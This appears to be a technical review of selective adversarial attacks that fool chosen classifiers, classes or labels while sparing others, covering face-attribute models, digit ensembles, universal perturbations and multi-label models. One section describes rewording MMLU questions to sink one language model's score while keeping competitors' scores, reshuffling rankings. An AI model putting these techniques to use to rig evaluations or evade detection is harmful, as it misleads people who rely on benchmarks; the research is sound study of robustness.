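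In the list method, sampled losses can make one candidate appear to dominate another by chance, so the attacker should compare all the candidates on the same large set of images.

Neither Belavadi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues use the list method. Each run of either attack produces one perturbation, for one setting of the weights or limits. Other published selective attacks may use the list method.

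## How well does protection work across separate models that read the same input?

When each prediction comes from its own network, the attacked and protected predictions share only the input. This is probably the easiest setting for a selective attack. Belavadi and colleagues tested it on two collections of face photos, with many splits of the predictions into attacked and protected sets.

### The set-up of the face experiments

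The CelebA test set has 993 photos, and four classifiers label each one for gender, glasses, age and "pretty". The UTKFace test set has 1,000 photos and three classifiers, for gender, age (over 30 or not) and ethnicity ("White" or not). For each classifier, the researchers fine-tuned a separate pretrained ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image network. The UTKFace classifiers are more accurate on clean photos than the CelebA ones, at 99% for gender, 97.2% for age and 100% for ethnicity.

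Every attack runs for 200 steps. The 2021 preprint by Belavadi and colleagues gives the budgets as 4 under L2 and 0.3 under L∞, with step sizes of 0.8 and 0.06. Both aims have a weight of 1, and the protected term uses the flipped-label loss.

The baseline attacks don't protect any predictions. They include plain PGD, the single-step fast gradient sign method, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary. For attacks on several classifiers at once, the baseline is PGD on the average of their losses. PGD is the fairest comparison because it has the same limit on the size of its changes to the input as the attacks that protect some predictions. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit. It cuts UTKFace gender accuracy to 0%, compared with 33.8% for PGD, but it may have used larger changes.

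Belavadi and colleagues use another baseline, which averages the perturbations computed for each attacked classifier, to argue that simple aggregation fails. This baseline is too weak to be useful. When the glasses classifier is the only target, the Carlini–Wagner version of the baseline leaves glasses accuracy at 93.76%, while the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on the same classifier lowers it to 3.63%.

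### What protection costs under the L2 budget

These are some of the CelebA results under L2, in percent accuracy:

| Attacked | Protected | Gender | Glasses | Age | "Pretty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 93.76 | 98.69 | 85.70 | 81.77 |
| gender | none | 3.73 | 88.42 | 64.05 | 59.62 |
| gender | glasses | 15.31 | 99.60 | 69.59 | 67.07 |
| gender | glasses, age | 17.32 | 99.30 | 91.74 | 70.69 |
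| gender | glasses, age, "pretty" | 13.60 | 98.49 | 91.24 | 75.93 |
| gender, glasses, age | none | 30.51 | 7.85 | 22.56 | 54.98 |
| gender, glasses, age | "pretty" | 45.72 | 30.92 | 42.70 | 86.20 |

Compared with plain PGD, the attack that protects glasses predictions produces 111 more correct glasses predictions and 115 fewer wrong gender predictions, an almost one-for-one trade-off.

Protecting all three other classifiers weakens the attack slightly less than protecting only the glasses classifier. The pattern is clearer when glasses is the target. Glasses accuracy falls from 17.22% with only gender protected to 10.17% with age also protected, and to 6.34% with all three others protected, close to the 3.63% under plain PGD.

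An extra condition can never make the best possible attack stronger, so the attack probably gets stronger with more protected classifiers because of how Belavadi and colleagues average the losses. The protected term is the mean over the protected classifiers, and the gradients of separate networks probably point in quite different directions. The mean of three gradients of equal length at right angles to each other is only 0.58 times as long as one of them. Adding protected classifiers therefore shrinks the protective part of each step and leaves more of it for the attack. Protection also weakens slightly, with gender accuracy in the same three attacks on glasses falling from 99.09% to 96.98% to 96.07%.

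Belavadi and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no fixed upper limit on the number of protected classifiers. Their results don't support this well, because they never protect more than three, and each one they add also changes the balance between degrading some predictions and preserving others.

Averaging weakens the attack on each target as more targets are added. With glasses protected, gender accuracy is 15.31% when gender is the only target, 28–29% with one other target, and 36.35% with two others. However, the extra targets also make the task harder, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of averaging.

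In the last row of the table, three classifiers are attacked and "pretty" is protected. The attacked classifiers keep between 31% and 46% accuracy, only partly because of the protection. Without it, gender accuracy is already 30.51%, because one small perturbation has to fool three networks. Protecting "pretty" raises each attacked accuracy by 15 to 23 percentage points. In two other splits with three targets, the "pretty" classifier is attacked and is harder to fool, keeping 47.83% and 63.75% accuracy.

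The accuracies also don't show how often an attack achieves all its goals on the same photo. When gender is attacked and the other three are protected, the four accuracies imply that the attack achieves all four goals on between 52% and 76% of photos. For the attack in the last row, the share could be anything from 0% to 54%. This share would matter to an attacker with one photo to alter, and it would be easy to count.

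On UTKFace, protection seems to weaken the attack more. When an L2 attack targets gender and protects age, gender accuracy is 47.6%, compared with 33.8% under plain PGD, and age accuracy rises from 82.7% to 95%. The paper's text overstates this benefit by comparing a protected age accuracy of 94.4% with 40.3% "after the PGD L2 attack against Gender". In the table, 40.3% is the age accuracy when age itself is attacked, so the correct comparison is again 82.7%.

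### A larger budget moves the cost to the protected side

Under L∞, the attack on CelebA gender hardly needs to compromise. Plain PGD takes gender accuracy to 0%, and it stays at 0% when the attacker protects glasses, glasses and age, glasses and "pretty", or all three. (The paper's text gives 41.39% for gender when glasses is protected. In the table, this is the accuracy on age.)

The protected classifiers have less reliable results. Glasses accuracy is 50.45% after plain PGD on gender, which is no better than guessing. Protection raises it to 82.28% when glasses is the only protected classifier, to about 72% when age or "pretty" is also protected, and to 96.68% when all three are. When gender and "pretty" are attacked and glasses and age are protected, age accuracy reaches 99.3%, but protection fails almost completely for glasses, which reaches only 54.68%.

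The step size may explain some of this erratic behaviour. An L∞ step moves nearly every pixel value by the full 0.06, so five steps can take a value from its original to the edge of the budget. The steps never get smaller, so the perturbation can keep overshooting a good solution, and the final accuracies may depend on when the attack stops.

Protection is weaker still for age on UTKFace. When the attack targets gender, age accuracy falls from 97.2% on clean photos to 80.9% if only age is protected, and to 61.4% if ethnicity is protected too. With three age bands instead of two, the attack that protects both age and ethnicity leaves age accuracy at 47.1%, hardly better than the 43.8% after plain PGD.

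How visible a budget of 0.3 is depends on the pixel scale, which the preprint doesn't state. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each colour value can change by up to 77 of its 256 levels, which would be obvious in a photo. One of the preprint's figures refers to a "normalized image", and under the usual normalisation for ResNet50, 0.3 would be about 17 levels. That is still twice the common limit of 8 levels in robustness tests. In the preprint's UTKFace examples, the plain L∞ attack on gender adds noise all over the picture.

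Belavadi and colleagues describe L∞ attacks as stronger than L2 attacks, but they gave the L∞ attacks a much larger budget. For a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard input for ResNet50, a perturbation that changes every value by 0.3 has an L2 norm of 116, which is 29 times the L2 budget of 4. An L2 perturbation of size 4, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.01. The L∞ results therefore mostly reflect the larger perturbation, which visibly alters the photo.

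### What happens to bystanders

Protecting one classifier does little for the ones the attacker leaves unprotected. When the L2 attack on CelebA gender protects glasses, accuracy still drops from its clean level by 16 percentage points for age and 15 for "pretty", somewhat less than after plain PGD. On UTKFace, protecting age during an L2 attack on gender does not help the ethnicity classifier. Its accuracy is 79.7%, compared with 80% after a plain L2 attack, and it rises to 96% only when the attacker also protects ethnicity.

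The "pretty" classifier's results may be worse than they look. It has the same accuracy, 68.18%, after two fast-gradient attacks under L∞, one on gender and one on glasses. This suggests that it gave every photo the same label and that about 68% of the photos have that label. If so, its 67.07% accuracy when it is not the target of the L2 attack is no better than always giving that label.

So an attacker who wants to stay undetected has to know which models will read the input. One who protects the glasses classifier but doesn't know about the age classifier will still cause noticeable errors in the age predictions.

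### Accuracy above the clean level

Over-protection, where an attack raises a protected classifier's accuracy above its clean level, is common on CelebA. It occurs in 26 of the 32 cases where a classifier was protected, across the 20 splits that Belavadi and colleagues tested under L2. The largest gain is on age, from 85.7% to 97.28%. On UTKFace, with the default weights, no protected accuracy exceeds its clean level under either budget.

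The difference probably comes from how many mistakes there were for the attack to correct. The CelebA age classifier gets 142 of the 993 clean photos wrong, while the UTKFace classifiers get at most 28 of 1,000 wrong.

In *Amicable Aid*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied the same effect without attacking any classifier. They reversed the usual search direction so that the perturbation helped the classifier, and found that this could raise confidence and correct misclassified images, even when the perturbation was so large that people could no longer recognise the picture. High protected accuracy, including in the L∞ results above, is therefore no evidence that the photo still looks normal.

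### Changing the weights

Belavadi and colleagues also varied the weights on UTKFace. This table gives the results for attacking gender and protecting age. A good attack makes gender accuracy low and keeps age accuracy high.

| Weights (attack, protection) | Gender, L2 | Age, L2 | Gender, L∞ | Age, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 60.9% | 96.3% | 4.6% | 93.4% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 47.3% | 95.9% | 4.2% | 79.3% |
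| 0.6, 0.4 | 36.5% | 95.8% | 5.8% | 62.9% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 34.2% | 93.4% | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 1, 1 (default) | 47.6% | 95.0% | 7.5% | 80.9% |

Under L2, the first four rows form a trade-off curve with a sharp bend. Moving from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4) lowers gender accuracy by 24.4 percentage points but age accuracy by only half a point. Moving on to (0.8, 0.2) lowers gender accuracy by another 2.3 points and age accuracy by 2.4. Most attackers would choose one of the last two settings.

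The curve also shows that, with suitable weights, protecting age barely weakens the attack on gender. Plain PGD gives 33.8% on gender and 82.7% on age. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) weaken the attack on gender by 0.4 points and preserve 10.7 points on age. Protection weakens the attack much more in the main UTKFace results because they use the default weights.

Under L∞, there is hardly any trade-off between attack and protection. Shifting weight from protection to the attack destroys the protection without strengthening the attack. The setting (0.2, 0.8) gives both a stronger attack and better protection than (0.6, 0.4), although the difference on gender is only 12 photos.

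The best weights are reversed when the attacker targets age and protects gender. Under L∞, (0.2, 0.8) leaves age accuracy at 49.1%, while (0.8, 0.2) cuts it to 11.3%. Gender accuracy stays at about 96% in both cases. Both attacks work better with the 0.8 on age, perhaps because the gender classifier has larger gradients with respect to the pixels and dominates the sum unless the weights compensate.

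That last result, 11.3% on age with gender at 95.9%, is also far better than plain PGD on age, which leaves age at 30% and gender at 50.2%. The best plain attack can't be weaker than the best selective attack, because an attacker with nothing to protect could use the same perturbation. The plain PGD baseline must therefore be well short of the strongest possible attack, and comparisons with it understate how much protection weakens an attack. One possible cause is that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes on photos the classifier is almost certain about. PGD can get stuck on these photos, whereas a protective term moves the image and may free it.

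The default weights do poorly. Belavadi and colleagues compared settings on four splits under each budget, and in seven of the eight cases another setting matches or beats the default on every attacked and protected classifier and beats it on at least one. But some of this may be noise or an unreported difference in settings. L∞ steps use only the signs of the combined gradient, so weights of (1, 1) should act exactly like (0.5, 0.5) and give results between the two neighbouring rows, but both of the default's L∞ accuracies in the table lie outside that range. Differences of a few points between settings are therefore unreliable, though the gap between 93.4% and 62.9% is too large to dismiss.

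### Networks trained for the same task

The face classifiers perform different tasks, so they may rely on different parts of the photo. Networks trained on the same task with the same data might fail together. Khan and colleagues tested this with their five handwritten-digit networks, which differ only in their starting weights. They used only images of zeros, and each network had at least 95% accuracy on ordinary test images.

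Their attack gives every network a desired label, which is a wrong digit for the attacked networks and zero for the protected ones. It then minimises

Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − eᵢ‖²,

where pᵢ is the list of probabilities that network i gives to the ten digits, and eᵢ is a list with 1 for the desired digit and 0 for the rest. Each term is at most 2, so no single network can dominate the sum, and a term fades out as its network approaches the desired answer. Khan and colleagues minimised this with a modified Carlini–Wagner attack. They also ran an iterated fast-gradient attack that used the cross-entropy instead.

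With two networks, the fast-gradient attack fooled one and spared the other on all 25 images, and the Carlini–Wagner version did so on most. With four networks, there are 15 ways to choose which ones to fool. Both methods made the attacked networks classify the zero as a nine, succeeding for all 15 choices on all 25 images. The fast-gradient attack also succeeded for all 15 choices when the wrong digit was chosen at random for each attacked network. Unlike the face results, these are counts of images on which every network gave the desired answer.

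The perturbations tended to be smaller when more of the four networks were under attack. Khan and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that their searches were far from optimal, perhaps because having to spare some networks keeps a perturbation small. But if that were the reason, the perturbations should have been larger when more networks were attacked, since fewer were spared.

The geometry of linear classifiers explains this better. Similar classifiers tend to fail together, so fooling all of them takes a smaller change than fooling some and sparing the rest. For four linear classifiers with equal scores and a cosine of 0.9 between every pair of weight vectors, fooling all four takes an L2 change only 1.04 times as large as fooling one without protecting the others. Fooling one while holding the other three scores fixed takes a change 2.75 times as large. The networks aren't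 linear, but the objective includes keeping the protected ones close to full confidence, which is similar to holding their scores fixed.

Khan and colleagues also measured the effect on a bystander, a third network that played no part in the attack. On images that fooled one network and spared a second, the bystander's average confidence in the true digit was 0.778, compared with 0.843 after an ordinary attack on a single network. Protecting one network therefore did more harm to the bystander. This makes sense if protection requires a larger perturbation, since larger perturbations tend to disturb every network more. In the CelebA experiments, where the perturbation budget is fixed, bystanders did slightly better with protection than without it.

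The friend-safe attack worked almost as well on face recognition as on handwritten digits, where its results were perfect. *Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* (2019) reports that the enemy system misidentified 92.2% of the altered faces and the friendly system recognised 91.4%.

### Language models that answer the same test questions

The models can also be language models that read the same written question. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) asked whether small changes to the wording of a test could lower one model's score without changing its competitors' scores. They used 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

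These attacks search through possible edits to the text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. BAE replaces words with alternatives that a smaller language model suggests, while DeepWordBug introduces typing errors. Both may change the question and the instructions but not the answer options, and other rules limit how much the text can differ from the original.

To make the search selective, Dubrovsky and colleagues added a rule that accepts an edit only if the target model gets the question wrong and the other two get it right. This is the constrained form of the problem, with conditions on predictions and no weights. The effect is clear when Mistral-7B is the target of BAE:

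| Model | Accuracy on original questions | After BAE | After BAE with the selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (target) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The rule removed the damage to the other models without weakening the attack on the target. Protection can weaken the attack in other cases, however. When the target was an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and the protected models were two smaller ones from the same family, BAE cut the target's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.52 without the rule, but only to 0.59 with it. Typing errors generally did less damage than word changes.

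Some of the study's largest apparent changes in accuracy are unusable because the earlier accuracy was measured on the full question set and the later one only on college chemistry questions. This affects several combinations, including one in which Llama-3.1-8B appears to fall from 0.69 to 0.32.

The remaining results are enough to change the models' rankings. Qwen2-7B was the best of the three models on the original questions. After BAE targeted it without the selective rule, its accuracy was 0.52, behind Llama's 0.60. With the rule, its accuracy fell to 0.47, below the 0.51 of Mistral-7B, which had started last. In another test, Qwen2-7B dropped from 0.74 to 0.58, below the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which rose from 0.58 to 0.62. The Llama models had a similar reversal, 0.60 against 0.59, but that difference is only about three questions and means little.

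Dubrovsky and colleagues also had a language model rewrite whole questions. They scored each rewrite on making the target fail and on leaving the other models' answers unchanged, with equal weight on each, then trained the rewriter to prefer rewrites with better scores. After three rounds, the target's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.71. Raising the target's accuracy was harder. It reached 0.86 only when they put 95% of the weight on the target, and Llama's accuracy then fell by 0.16.

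The search checks every edit against the protected models, which partly explains their high scores. A stronger test includes bystanders, which are models not used in the search. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* (2026) reports such a test, again on MMLU. With Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as targets, accuracy fell by 0.38 to 0.44 on the target, by at most 0.04 on the protected models and by at most 0.10 on the bystanders. The bystanders lost more accuracy than the protected models, as in the face experiments, but much less than the target. The wording changes must therefore exploit weaknesses that are largely specific to one model.

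The types of edit that worked also differed between models. Near-synonyms and changes of tone or capitalisation more often misled Gemma, while cruder substitutions that damaged the technical terms a question depends on more often misled Qwen.

The cruder edits make it unclear what counts as a failure. If an edit damages a key term, the question may have a different correct answer or none. A model that still picks the original option might have memorized the question, and Dubrovsky and colleagues acknowledge that parts of MMLU may have been in the models' training data. The selective rule would then favour edits where the protected models rely on memorized answers and the target responds to the altered text. Asking people to answer the edited questions would show how often this happens.

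## Can an attack pick out classes or labels within one classifier?

Separate networks share only the image, so a perturbation can often disturb one and spare the rest. Classes within a single network also share nearly all the weights that process the image, which makes them harder to attack selectively. The class-selective attack of Zhang and colleagues is harder still because it adds the same perturbation to every image. That perturbation might have to make the network fail on photos of sharks without changing its predictions on any other photos.

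### Training the perturbation

Let zₖ be the network's logit for class k, and let c be the class it predicts for the clean image. For an image from an attacked class, the loss is the lead of class c over its nearest rival, cut off at zero:

max( 0, z_c(x + δ) − maxᵢ≠c zᵢ(x + δ) ).

This takes the place of the negative attacked loss. For an image from a protected class, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on class c. The attacker minimises α times the first loss plus β times the second, and Zhang and colleagues set both weights to 1. Starting from δ = 0, each training step goes as follows:

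1. Draw half of the batch at random from the attacked classes and half from the protected classes.
2. Add δ to every image and compute the weighted sum of the two losses.
3. Update δ along the gradient with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value.
4. Bring δ back within the L∞ budget.

The half-and-half rule matters because the attacked classes are usually few. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, has 100 classes, so with five under attack, a random batch of 128 images contains only about six from those five. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost, starting from 65.2% on the attacked classes and 70.4% on the protected ones.

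| Training images | Weights (α, β) | Loss on attacked classes | Loss on protected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacked classes only | 1, 0 | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| random batches | 1, 1 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| random batches | 19, 1 | 48.2 | 19.4 |
| half and half | 1, 1 | 48.8 | 17.3 |

Training on the attacked classes alone ruins the protected ones too, leaving them at 16.8%. With random batches and equal weights, the attack has almost no effect. Giving attacked images a weight of 19 makes up for their scarcity in random batches and works almost as well as using balanced batches. The remaining gap probably comes from noisy gradient estimates, since about six attacked images supply half of the total weight in each step, compared with 64 in a balanced batch.

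### Why a bounded loss helps

For the attacked classes, Zhang and colleagues also tried two losses without a cut-off, the negative cross-entropy and the logit of class c alone. This table shows how many points of accuracy were lost when cross-entropy was used to protect the other classes. CIFAR-10 is a similar collection with ten classes, five of which were attacked.

| Attacked loss | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, protected | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, protected |
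|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative cross-entropy | 84.4 | 48.5 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| logit of class c | 85.7 | 24.1 | 63.4 | 47.1 |
| bounded lead | 81.9 | 10.2 | 48.8 | 17.3 |

On CIFAR-10, switching from the cross-entropy to the bounded loss weakens the attack by 2.5 points and reduces the damage to the protected classes by 38 points. On CIFAR-100, the same switch weakens the attack by 11.6 points and reduces the damage by 33.

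As with single images, the cut-off stops predictions that are already wrong from contributing to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues suspect that lowering the right class's logit is also easier than raising it in a well-trained network, so an attack term without a cut-off tends to outweigh the term that preserves predictions.

The protection loss can also overpower the attack loss. When the bounded attack was paired with an unbounded logit loss for protection, the attacked classes on CIFAR-100 lost only 23.4 points and the protected classes lost 7.2. Cross-entropy suits protection better because its gradient shrinks once a prediction is safe.

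### How selective is the result?

The attack separates targeted from protected classes most clearly on CIFAR-10. On ResNet20, a 20-layer network, attacking classes 0 to 4 cut their accuracy by 81.5 points and that of the other five classes by 10.2. Attacking the other five instead cut the accuracy of classes 0 to 4 by 17.4 points, so the choice of classes matters even when the number attacked is the same.

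On CIFAR-100, the attack becomes less selective as the attacked set grows from a few classes to many. With five classes under attack on ResNet56, the attacked classes lost 49.0 points and the protected ones lost 16.5. With 20 classes, the losses were 34.9 and 22.4. The attack worked best with at most 10 or more than 90 classes under attack. Results also varied widely between groups of related classes. Attacking large natural outdoor scenes cut those classes by 67.6 points and the others by 12.1, while attacking flowers cut them by 30.8 and the others by 24.2.

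On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues attacked three of the 1,000 classes at a time. The best result was on aircraft with ResNet152, where the attacked classes lost 78.7 points and the rest lost 16.1. The attack was barely selective in the worst case, space objects with VGG16, where the losses were 20.0 and 18.5 points.

Even the best of these attacks lowers overall accuracy from 78% to 62%, which anyone who monitors the system would notice. Accuracy falls by 78.7 points on the three targeted classes and by 16.1 points on the other 997. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so that means about 118 new errors in the targeted classes and about 8,000 in the rest. To go unnoticed, an attack would have to keep the loss on protected classes to a point or two, and none of the ImageNet attacks comes close to that.

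The perturbations also lose selectivity when applied to another network. The aircraft perturbation made for ResNet152 lowered VGG16's performance by 54.7 points on aircraft and 25.4 points on everything else. The perturbation made for VGG16 had almost no effect on ResNet152.

### Why one perturbation for all images is harder

An attacker perturbing a single image can adjust thousands of pixel values to control a handful of predictions. For linear classifiers, having so many more values than predictions normally guarantees a solution if the perturbation budget is large enough. But a universal perturbation has to satisfy a condition for every image, and on CIFAR-100 it has only 3,072 values for 50,000 training images. The attacker therefore has to accept success on most images rather than all of them.

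If the network were linear, the same perturbation δ could work on many images. Adding it would change each class's logit by the same amount on every image, so the attacker could lower the "shark" logit without changing the others. Shark photos would then be classified as their runner-up class, and other photos would keep their labels.

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) started from this idea in *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They removed the non-linear parts of a network and used its weights, without any training images, to compute a perturbation that lowers one class's logit relative to the average of the others. The computation takes seconds. The perturbations fooled five ImageNet networks on between 34% and 52% of images of the chosen class, averaged over classes, compared with 8–10% for random noise. The method has no loss term to protect other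 predictions, and it raises the other logits by unequal amounts, so images of other classes can change label too.

In a real network, the effect of δ depends on the image, but often not in the way a selective attacker needs. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes evidence that a universal perturbation itself acts as a strong feature and dominates the prediction, while the image underneath behaves like noise. In a selective attack, the image must still determine the prediction so that the network can distinguish protected photos from attacked ones.

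### Choosing the wrong class as well

The conflict gets worse if the attacker also fixes the wrong answer. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, move images from one "source" class to one "sink" class, for example from "turn right" signs to "turn left". The attacked loss has two parts. The first is the bounded lead from before. The second is

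max( −D, maxᵢ≠s zᵢ(x + δ) − z_s(x + δ) ),

where s is the sink class. It stops pushing once the sink leads every other class by D. Balanced batches and a cross-entropy loss with weight α protect the other classes.

Raising the sink's logit tends to push images of every class into the sink, whereas lowering the source's logit mainly affects source images. Without the protected loss, the network also assigned 98.7% of images from the other classes to the sink on CIFAR-10, and 74.5% on ImageNet. The next table shows the percentage of images assigned to the sink at different protection weights.

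| α | CIFAR-10, source | CIFAR-10, others | ImageNet, source | ImageNet, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0 | 68.4 | 98.0 | 60.6 |
| 0.5 | 90.1 | 37.8 | 94.0 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 28.0 | 94.0 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 15.3 | 90.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Benz and colleagues use α = 1 in their other experiments. On ImageNet, doubling α would have weakened the attack on the targeted classes by 4 points and reduced the damage to other classes by 12 points. On CIFAR-10, the same change would have reduced both by about the same amount.

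The columns for the other classes understate the damage because they count only images classified as the sink class. If the perturbation pushes a protected image into a different wrong class, that image is counted as unharmed.

The attacks worked best on German traffic signs, where one moved every image of its source class to the sink and at most 1.6% of the others. Benz and colleagues suggest that signs of one type look so alike that a single pattern can target them. They also tested a perturbation that was confined to a small circle but could change those pixels freely. An attacker could print such a patch and place it in a scene. In three tests on ImageNet, the patch moved 80–96% of source images, but also 42–45% of the others.

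### Flipping some labels of one image

A multi-label model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, so the attacker can go back to perturbing one image at a time. Song and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation that flips every label in an attacked set A and leaves every label in a protected set B unchanged. This is the same constrained problem as for separate binary classifiers, except that one network makes all the predictions. They replace each condition with a penalty that is zero once the label is on the desired side of the 0.5 threshold. They try ten values for the weight on the penalties and keep the perturbation that meets the most conditions.

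That last rule is risky with large protected sets. If the attacker wants to flip 2 labels out of 20, the unaltered image already meets 18 of the 20 conditions. A perturbation that flips one attacked label but changes two protected ones would score worse than no attack, regardless of the attacker's priorities.

The main test used 1,000 photos with 20 possible labels. The attack had to remove one label, add another and leave the other 18 unchanged. The size of a perturbation is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

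| Method | Attacked labels that didn't flip | Protected labels that flipped | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-step sign attack | 90.5% | 0.6% | 5.9 |
| repeated linear approximation | 71.5% | 0.8% | 11.1 |
| penalties | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| label ranking | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.2 |

The ranking method requires every label that should be absent to score below every label that should be present, and pushes the flipped labels to the two ends of the ranking. The penalty method stops near the threshold, while the ranking method moves labels further past it, which may explain both its perfect success and its larger perturbations. The linear approximation aims for exact values where inequalities would be enough, a weakness it shares with the pseudo-inverse step that Megyeri and colleagues tested.

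With 18 protected labels, a protected error rate of 0.6% amounts to about one error for every ten photos. In the smaller test, where the goal was to remove only the "person" label, the ranking method succeeded on all 100 photos without changing any other label.

### When protected labels contradict the attacked ones

Later work fixes the budget and protects every label outside the attacked set. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) minimises the equal-weight sum of an attack loss and a preservation loss, each summed over its labels, under an L∞ budget. But preserving every other label can make the attack detectable. If the attacker removes "vehicle" from a photo's labels and preserves "car", the model predicts "car" without "vehicle". Removing "boat" and preserving "vehicle" can leave "vehicle" without any specific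 type of vehicle.

An attacker who worries about such contradictions has a third objective, which is that the predictions make sense together. Mahmood and Elhamifar don't add a third loss for it. They decide which labels must change together and move them from the protected set to the attacked set before the attack starts. To do this they arrange the labels in a tree, using the lexical database WordNet, and work outwards from the label to be removed:

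- **Downwards:** remove every more specific label that is present. Removing "vehicle" also removes "car" and "truck".
- **Upwards:** remove the more general label, unless another present label still supports it. Removing "bicycle" also removes "wheeled vehicle", but not if the photo has a car in it.

The attack then flips this larger set and keeps all the other labels unchanged. The study compared four attacks on one label, with a budget of 0.004 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and checked all the predictions against the tree. In this study, PASCAL VOC has 35 labels, including general ones such as "vehicle", and NUS-WIDE has 116. The table gives the percentage of images for one model, ML-GCN, which learns relationships between labels.

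| Attack | VOC, label flipped | VOC, flipped and consistent | NUS-WIDE, label flipped | NUS-WIDE, flipped and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flip the label only | 100 | 28.1 | 100 | 4.8 |
| flip the label, hold all others | 99.1 | 5.1 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
| flip related labels too | 100 | 55.0 | 99.8 | 15.7 |
| flip related labels, hold the rest | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

On VOC, contradictions were more common with full protection than with none. An unprotected attack that removes "boat" often removes "vehicle" too, because the model has learned to predict the two together. Protection keeps "vehicle" in the output.

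The near-perfect results in the last row are less impressive because the attacker and the checker use the same tree. If the clean predictions are consistent and the attack flips exactly the labels it selects, the altered predictions are almost guaranteed to pass the check. A defender with different rules might still find contradictions.

When a general label is present, the formal check requires at least one more specific label to be present too, but as written it doesn't forbid "car" without "vehicle". The selection procedure avoids that contradiction anyway.

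### Holding thousands of labels

The preservation term is a sum, so its influence can grow with the number of labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels. The gradients of the two objectives often pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the attack's success fell sharply as they attacked more labels at once. They suspect that the model has learned spurious links between labels that often appear together, so attacking one while preserving the other requires opposing changes to the image.

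They instead try to keep the total protected loss at its clean value, without lowering it further. To first order, this means moving at right angles to g, the gradient of the protected loss. The method takes the sign of the attacked loss's gradient, subtracts the part that lies along g, and scales the result to the budget. It projects after taking signs because taking signs last could tilt the step back towards raising the protected loss. The projection depends only on the direction of g, so a very large protected gradient can't dominate the step.

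If raising the attacked loss would also raise the protected loss, the method can instead use the sum of the two objectives' gradients, each scaled to length 1. This sum is the common descent direction for the scaled gradients, but under the L∞ budget the attack again uses only the sign of each component.

With the ML-GCN model on VOC and a budget of 0.01, the new method flipped the chosen label on every photo and gave consistent predictions on 99.4%. The weighted sum flipped the label on 99.9% but gave consistent predictions on only 68.9%. The 2022 study reported 5.1% consistency for the same kind of attack, so the size of the consistency problem depends heavily on the set-up. An attack based on linear programming changed only 0.1% of unrelated labels, but it succeeded on just 56% of photos and failed to converge on OpenImages.

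Holding the total level steady doesn't keep every label unchanged, as with a limit on a segmentation loss. On OpenImages, successful attacks on one label changed 0.32% of unrelated labels with both the new method and the weighted sum. That is about 30 labels per image, compared with about 45 for an attack that doesn't protect other labels.

### One perturbation for each label

*Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) combines the two problems in a fixed perturbation that removes or adds chosen labels on any image. The loss for protected labels is zero until one of their predictions flips, so labels that keep their predictions contribute nothing to the gradient. The main obstacle is the number of possible sets of labels to attack. Even 25 labels allow more than 53,000 sets of five, and each set would need its own training run.

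Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore train one perturbation per label and add up the ones they need. In a test with 100 OpenImages labels, the sum of five separately trained perturbations flipped all five target labels on only 0.4% of images. They instead train each perturbation with random mixtures of the others added to it, and keep all the perturbations at right angles to each other. The resulting sums succeeded on 95.2% of images, almost as often as a perturbation trained for that exact set of labels (95.7%). Both methods changed about 1% of the other labels.

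The results also suggest that labels are harder to protect with a universal perturbation than with an image-specific one. On NUS-WIDE, with models of the same type, the image-specific attack from 2024 changed 0.8% of unrelated labels when it attacked one label. A universal perturbation trained directly for one label changed 6.2%. The comparison is rough because the universal attack had five times the budget and a smaller selection of labels. Raising the weight on protection from 15 to 30 reduced the universal perturbation's unwanted changes from 6.5% to 4.4%, but also lowered its success rate from 99.1% to 93.1%.

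## Do adaptive weights give better attacks than fixed ones?

An attacker who combines the attacked and protected losses in a weighted sum can keep the same weights for every image and step, or adjust them as the attack proceeds. Adjusting them saves tuning time, but whether it makes selective attacks stronger is much less clear.

### Reasons to adapt

The right balance of weights depends on the image, as the two-pixel example showed. It also depends on which predictions are attacked and which are protected. On UTKFace, the best weights for attacking gender and protecting age were the reverse of the best weights for attacking age and protecting gender. The right balance also shifts during a run, because cross-entropy gradients grow and shrink as predictions change.

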